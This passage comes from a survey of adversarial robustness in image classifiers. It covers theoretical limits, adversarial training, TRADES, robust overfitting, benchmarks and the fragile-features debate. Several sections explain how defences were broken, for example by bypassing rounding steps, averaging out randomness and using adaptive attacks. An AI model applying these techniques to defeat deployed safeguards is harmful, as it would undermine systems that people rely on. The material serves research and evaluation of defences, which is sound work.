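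The bound is also weak for ℓ∞ perturbations, the most common kind in robustness tests. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1. A sharper version helps if a class occupies only a small part of the cube. If each of a thousand classes were spread evenly over its own thousandth of the cube, at least 23% of images would have a class-changing perturbation within 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets nearly attain their ℓ∞ bound, so better proofs would not remove the weakness.

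*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses an assumption closer to real photographs, that a smooth generator turns k independent Gaussian numbers into an image, much as some neural networks do. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no predicted class covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose predicted class can be changed by a perturbation of size at most η is at least 1 − 1.25·exp(−η²/2L²). For η = 2L, this lower bound is 83%.

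A typical image has length √k after suitable scaling, so the bound depends on the number of hidden factors k, not on the number of pixels. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 but 2% for k = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if people withstand small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

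Theorems about perfect classifiers can count changes of prediction that are not mistakes, so they do not necessarily prove more than theorems about errors. If classes fill the space and touch, the perturbed image may truly belong to the other class. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a perturbed input only if the classifier gets it wrong. They note that Fawzi and colleagues count any change of prediction, and that the two definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. This is true only if small perturbations do not change what a picture shows, which cannot be assumed when classes touch.

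### Data that allow robust classifiers

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a condition that data must meet to escape the universal limits: a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a small volume. A classifier is robust at an input only if the input lies at least ε inside the region assigned to its class. In high dimensions, very little of a region is that far from its edge. In a ball of radius 1 with d = 3,072, only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume lie more than 0.01 below the surface. For nearly all images of a class to be safe, they must fit into this small remainder. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is different from concentration of measure.

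Packing alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same small region. If the regions are also more than 2ε apart, assigning every input within ε of a region to that region's class gives a robust classifier. If the regions overlap or come too close for a small share of the data, robust accuracy falls by at most that share.

A counterexample to universal vulnerability places two classes on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit towards P, so U is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push only points in the outer tenth of the small class across it. Almost all of the large class lies near the equator relative to P,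 far from the cut. The example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a bounded density, and it shows that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable.

Shafahi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with enlarged MNIST digits. They proved that replacing every pixel with a b by b block of copies multiplies the limit on ℓ2 robustness by exactly b. The ℓ2 norm of every image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit relative to the norm stays the same however large d becomes. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to attack on the larger digits. This loss of robustness therefore comes from training, as with the enlarged photographs of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

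The kind of image affects vulnerability more than its dimension does. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have d = 3,136, almost the same as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these photographs are less strongly correlated, so the classes are less tightly packed.

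### How close real classifiers come to the limits

If concentration of measure were the main cause of adversarial examples, trained networks should be about as robust as the limits allow. This was true of networks trained on the two spheres, but those trained on real images are less robust than that.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of errors on MNIST that would be far from most digits. They chose a half-space in the direction in which the digits vary most and adjusted it to contain 1% of the digits. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate. No trained model makes its errors in that half-space, but its existence shows that the error rate alone does not force errors to be as close as the network's. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, unlike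 points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated their limit on robustness using a generator with 100 hidden factors. For CIFAR-10, the limit means that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. The corresponding measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% after adversarial training, so the limit was 50 times the robustness of the better network. Part of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, because the same limit expressed in terms of the hidden factors was only about four to six times the measured values.

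*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration directly from images, without needing a generator. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, it found a large gap in most settings between the robust error of the best models at the time and the limit that concentration implies. This result counts against the suspicion of Shafahi and colleagues that their adversarially trained MNIST networks were already near the limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated the same kind of limit, which it calls intrinsic robustness and defines as the highest robust accuracy that any imperfect classifier can achieve on the task.

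*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in four datasets were much farther apart than the usual ε. If this holds for the whole distribution, assigning each input to the class with the nearest images gives an accurate and robust classifier, because a perturbation shorter than half the gap between classes cannot change which class is nearest. The paper also constructed proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

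This is strong evidence that vulnerability is not inevitable at the usual radii, but it comes from a finite sample of images, and unseen images could lie closer to another class. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image that a class could contain, whereas a learning algorithm is given only n of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any n, there is a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn. Yet every learning algorithm given n examples has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family.

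### When the network's shape is the obstacle

A robust classifier may also exist but be unattainable for networks of a particular size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved that, for any given depth and layer widths, there is a data distribution on which every accurate feed-forward network of that shape is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though the classes are well separated. A deeper or wider network can be both accurate and stable on the same data.

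In this theorem, the vulnerability comes from fixing the architecture before considering the data. A larger network avoids the problem on the distribution the theorem constructs, but the theorem also applies to the larger architecture, with a different distribution. It therefore rules out any guarantee that a fixed architecture will be stable whenever it is accurate. Because the data are specially constructed, it does not show that networks used on photographs are too small.

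Bastounis and colleagues also describe their earlier result for architectures large enough to allow robust networks. Two networks with the same architecture and almost identical parameters can both be perfectly accurate on certain data, though one is robust and the other fragile. Accuracy therefore gives no indication of whether a network is robust in such cases.

### What carries over to photographs

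The theorems' weakest assumption, that the classifier makes some errors, holds for real classifiers. Their assumptions about data are much less realistic. Pixel values are far from independent, natural images vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and image classes occupy tiny, apparently well-separated parts of the cube. The theorems' limits on robustness are too loose to explain why an ordinary network fails at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or less.

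Bastounis and colleagues view the theory more favourably, as a plausible high-level explanation of the observed vulnerability, though they acknowledge a gap between rigorous results and practice. The measurements support a narrower claim, that concentration of measure explains how errors can be so rare that a classifier passes millions of random tests, yet still lie near almost every input. Concentration doesn't explain why the errors of networks trained on images are so much closer to the inputs than it requires.

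The theory also offers an explanation of transfer that does not depend on linear models. Under the smooth-generator assumption, Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, a single perturbation of an image can usually fool both. The guaranteed share of images with such a perturbation is only 2δ lower than the bound for one classifier. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so requiring a perturbation to fool both lowers the guarantee only slightly.

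The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Bastounis and colleagues argue that such unquantified requirements must take inevitability results into account. Every classification task has some perturbation radius beyond which robustness and accuracy are incompatible, so a requirement needs to state a radius and a measure of perturbation size. For small radii on image data, however, the measured limits allow classifiers far more robust than the ones tested, so they are a weak excuse for poor robustness.

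## Training on worst-case inputs and testing the result

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the training images themselves and puts no value on a low loss at the images around them. The direct remedy is to change what training minimises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the parameters θ that minimise

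average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training image, y its label, δ a perturbation and J the loss. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current network, and the minimisation outside is training. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them around 1940.

The three-pixel classifier labels the plain grey image correctly, with a margin of 0.06. Its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class, is 0.664. At ε = 0.02, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, to −0.04, so the classifier mislabels the image and the loss rises to 0.713. Min-max training changes the weights to reduce this higher loss, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss on the original, correctly labelled image.

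If the largest loss within ε of an image is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the true class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere within ε, so no permitted attack can succeed. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network.

### One training step

Adversarial training approximates the criterion. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and each step of their training went as follows:

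1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the network's current parameters and seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Move the parameters a little against that gradient.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch, because the changed network has different weak points.

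Every attack step needs its own pass forwards and backwards through the network, so a ten-step attack makes training roughly ten times as expensive.

Step 3 is not obviously legitimate, because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the step when the loss is smooth and the worst-case input is exact, since the gradient at that input then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

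### Why the result carries no guarantee

PGD returns a perturbation within ε, and the loss there can't exceed the true maximum. As Brau and colleagues put it, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value of that bound doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is also low.

Mądry and colleagues nevertheless had some evidence that PGD searches well. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that there could be isolated, much worse perturbations that such searches rarely reach.

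Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. This was a large improvement over an undefended network, which would have scored close to zero, but the drop under stronger attacks shows that each figure is only an upper estimate of the network's worst-case accuracy.

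### TRADES and the problem of training too long

The best-known variant of adversarial training starts from a simple split. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the network already misclassifies it or because the network gets it right but a decision boundary lies within ε. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each kind of error its own term in the loss:

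J(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of J(f(x), f(x′))

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The other term penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the clean image whether or not the answer is right. Because this term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images. In this method, called TRADES, the designer sets the balance between the two terms with β. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

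On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under 1,000 steps, the accuracy of TRADES fell only to 56.4%.

Most of TRADES's lead over plain adversarial training came from stopping training early. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust accuracy on test images throughout plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on perturbed training images kept improving. Stopped at its peak, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published result also depended on early stopping. When trained to the end, TRADES lost its advantage too, finishing at 49.4%. Rice and colleagues chose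 the stopping point using test images, which slightly inflates the peak, but not by enough to explain an eight-point drop.

This drop in robust test accuracy as training continues is called robust overfitting. It is surprising because ordinary networks can usually be trained until they fit every training example without losing test accuracy. The drop also occurred on other image datasets and with ℓ2 perturbations. It was worst on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks did not prevent it. Standard remedies, such as penalties on large weights, did no better than stopping training early. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust network than early stopping.

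### Defences that only hid their gradients

Many papers in those years reported better results for other defences than for adversarial training, but most of those results were wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still existed but the gradient no longer led to them.

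Some of these defences put a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, in front of the network. If a defence rounds pixel values to one decimal place, 0.537 and 0.538 both become 0.5. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show PGD how to change the input. But over larger changes, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original. An attacker can therefore run the real defence forwards and, when computing the gradient, treat the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

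Other defences transformed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one transformation was unreliable for the next. An attacker can solve this by averaging the gradient over many transformations. A few defences passed the image through a long loop of computations that made the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues bypassed the loop by rewriting the attack in terms of a different variable.

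These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used without additional adversarial training. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47%. Its robustness was modest but real, and this serious test did not refute their conjecture about gradient attacks.

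Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is misleading: single-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, an attacker without the gradients beats one who has them, or random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack's success rate should also rise with ε and reach 100% when ε is large enough, since an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey.

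### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against such attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined from recent leading conferences, using only existing techniques. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence.

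Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The original attacks also tended to be too complicated, and Tramèr and colleagues generally did better with plain gradient steps on a well-chosen loss.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the local gradient is little use for finding an attack, as the designers intended. But an attacker can use the network's output scores alone, or attack a smoother approximation of the network. Several designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and the combination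 was often less robust than adversarial training by itself. The hidden gradients had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was trained on easy perturbations.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless. It does mean that a designer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that it is robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this pattern of broken defences back to earlier work by Carlini and Wagner that evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. The 2026 paper counts adversarial training among the defences that have held up, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models.

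### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Having experts examine every defence takes a lot of work, so researchers also needed a standard minimum test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built one by fixing two faults in PGD.

The first fault of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best perturbation so far.

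The other fault is the cross-entropy loss. When the true class's score is 20 above the second-highest and all other scores are far lower, the second class's probability is about 2 in a billion, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. With a still larger lead, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient would still work, but zero has no sign. A network can therefore look robust just because its scores are large. Croce and Hein instead divide the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 9 and 5, the ratio is 1/5, and it stays 1/5 if all the scores are multiplied by a thousand.

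AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: the improved PGD with cross-entropy, the same search with the new loss aimed at nine wrong classes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

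How much a defense appears to help still depends on the attack used to test it. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, a gain less than a third as large.

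Using a fixed set of attacks seems to conflict with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by excluding some models from its public ranking: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness when classifying, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. AutoAttack is fairly reliable on the remaining models. It flags results that look doubtful, and if somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking shows the lower accuracy. The exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy, but they also leave out some defences that may work.

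### Generated training images and a scaling law

The top CIFAR-10 entry in RobustBench in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Much of the later progress came from training on artificial images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images by removing the noise in stages, can produce millions more. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training on these generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

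Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more images and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using the TRADES loss. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance from real photographs that is zero for a perfect generator. To the results they fitted the formula

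J = A/Pᵃ + B/nᵇ + E

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. A, B, E and the exponents come from the fit, and B and E also depend on image quality. More parameters shrink the left-hand term and more images shrink the middle one, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Better images lower E. It was about 0.56 for one of the best generators, and the fit put it at about 0.48 for a perfect one.

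The formula implied that the numbers of parameters and training images should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous best network was too large for its data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of that size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point more. A larger network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy, then the best result for this setting. A network trained without any real CIFAR-10 photographs reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

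The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. With perfect generated images, the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues equated this to 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The shape of the curve is better supported than the 90% and 10³⁰ figures. The team's best network had needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion. It also covers only one family of networks and assumes a perfect image generator, which nobody has.

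### Whether people still recognise the images

A ceiling of 90% might be an artifact of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for another explanation in the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified, either unaltered or after AutoAttack had altered them. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

The participants' accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, some 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few participants recognised the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most participants agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had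 in effect changed the object shown. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

So when the target is a highly robust network, the assumption that a perturbation within 8/255 leaves the true class unchanged fails for about 7% of the test set. Such a network's prediction changes mostly when an image starts to look like something else, so attacks on it produce more changes that people can see.

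The match between the two 90% figures deserves less weight. The three people were all members of the research team, and nobody attacked their vision directly, so their 90.5% does not measure human robust accuracy. They also got roughly one in nine of the original photographs wrong, which accounts for about three of the nine and a half points missing from their score. Those errors reflect the small, blurry pictures more than the attack.

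### Results up to 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the RobustBench entries in July 2026. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. This model has the same depth and width as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. All 98 entries date from 2018 to 2024.

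| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.4% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| RobustBench leader, 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | AutoAttack and one more |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| RobustBench leader, July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
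| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.1% | 72.0% | AutoAttack |

The slowdown fits the 2024 forecast that additional scale would bring small gains, but it doesn't confirm it. Nobody has trained a network with close to the amount of computation needed to reach the predicted ceiling. Researchers may also have moved to other problems, which would help explain why the ranking has no entries from 2025 or 2026.

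Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model's internal activations in adversarial training, as well as the images it produces. They feed a slightly noisy copy of each clean image to the frozen diffusion model and record the activations in its middle layers. The classifier receives the attacked image, and a small additional network converts its activations to the same form as the diffusion model's. An extra loss term rewards similarity between the two sets of activations, so the classifier learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the clean one. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so classification requires no extra computation.

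With 50 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 72.0% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, one network's robust accuracy rose from 54.3% to 56.4% and its clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3%. The benefit was largest when training data were scarce. Without generated images, a CIFAR-10 network gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

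The noise alone does not explain the gains. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which is lower than with no added term. The diffusion model apparently learns features from generating images that a classifier does not learn. But these features are not robust enough to use directly. A simple classifier built on the frozen diffusion model withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one at the usual radius.

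## Fragile features and the price of robustness in accuracy, data and computation

Adversarial training usually costs some clean accuracy, and the cost grows with the radius. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ radii and attacked it at the radius used in training:

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
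|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. Perturbed images might be expected to have this effect, since they are extra training examples with correct labels. But the benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss.

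### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with a two-class task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d − 1 values is ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak values and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak value matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak values is therefore more accurate than one that uses only x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

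An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak value by 0.06 against the label. The mean of each value moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average of the values has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in each value. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the sign of x₁.

Relying on x₁ a little more does not solve this problem. Suppose the attacker alters an input of class +1 with x₁ = +1 so that its weak values look like those of class −1. The input is then statistically identical to an unaltered input of class −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong, so a classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other.

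Among 10,000 unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong on about 500. A classifier with 1% clean error misclassifies 100 inputs. Its robust accuracy is highest if all 100 are among those 500, so that it follows the reliable feature on a fifth of them. After the attack, the other 9,500 inputs look just like those 500, so the classifier gets a fifth of them right, or 1,900. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

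Any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), regardless of how much data it was trained on. With p = 0.95, the limit is 76% at 4% clean error and 95% at 5%. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the 95% limit.

Ordinary training also fails to find the robust classifier that exists. For a linear classifier with unlimited data and slightly stronger weak values, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights on the weak values to zero and gives 95% clean and robust accuracy. If a weak value has correlation η with the label, a weight w on it adds ηw to the average margin, but an attacker can subtract εw. The value is therefore worth using only if η exceeds ε.

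Linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s behaved in the same way. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised the classifier's clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

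### Evidence for fragile features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs also contain such features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. When each input x has a label y of +1 or −1, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust, or fragile.

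A feature can be precise and still fragile. Suppose one input value is the label y = ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 1, and another is 0.1y plus noise with standard deviation 0.02. The most accurate linear classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, so the second gets 250 times the weight of the first. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift the second value's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. Ilyas and colleagues proved for Gaussian classes that ℓ2 adversarial training behaves as if every direction had extra variance, which reduces the weight on such small, precise signals.

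To test whether fragile features help on real images, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a new class, either at random or by always moving to the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 until the network predicts the new class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the new class as its label.

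A picture that people still see as a dog might now have the label "cat". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled with a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled with the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

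Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the stricter test because it consistently pairs the visible content of images with a wrong label, so a network that learned only from visible content would get almost every test image wrong. In the random version, the perturbations may also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, and the network could learn a little from those.

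Another experiment tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that this network ignores come from the random starting image and are therefore uncorrelated with the label. The researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as a control.

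| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when only the data was changed, so the fragility comes partly from the data. But the network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, so either the filtering left some fragile features in the data or these features are not the only cause of the fragility.

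Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs would learn many of the same fragile features, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

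In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no features useful to another network. He searched for perturbations that make one CIFAR-10 network predict a chosen class while ten other networks of the same design still classify the image correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations on the new network.

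He then repeated the next-class experiment with them. A network trained on the new images classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, as expected if it had learned from the visible content. With PGD perturbations, it classified 23.7% correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class, so even then visible content had more influence than fragile features. With ℓ2 perturbations, it was correct more often (33.2%) than it chose the next class (27.3%).

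Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, repairing the accidental flaws in networks will not remove the problem. They also pointed out that their account of transfer predicts that a new model will learn nothing useful from perturbations that do not transfer between models. Both points seem right, and the disagreement is mostly over how much of the vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from accidental flaws.

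Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, by any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.9. When a network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability in this task came from fitting wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change steeply between neighbouring inputs.

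### Features that share dimensions

A rival account is based on superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two features in one dimension. One feature can use positive values and the other negative ones, so they interfere only when both are active. If both are rarely active, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, although no linear decoder can.

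When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small, but an attacker can activate many. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others, raising each of the 200 by 0.05 raises the first by 0.5. These small effects add up linearly, as changes to pixels do in the fast gradient sign method.

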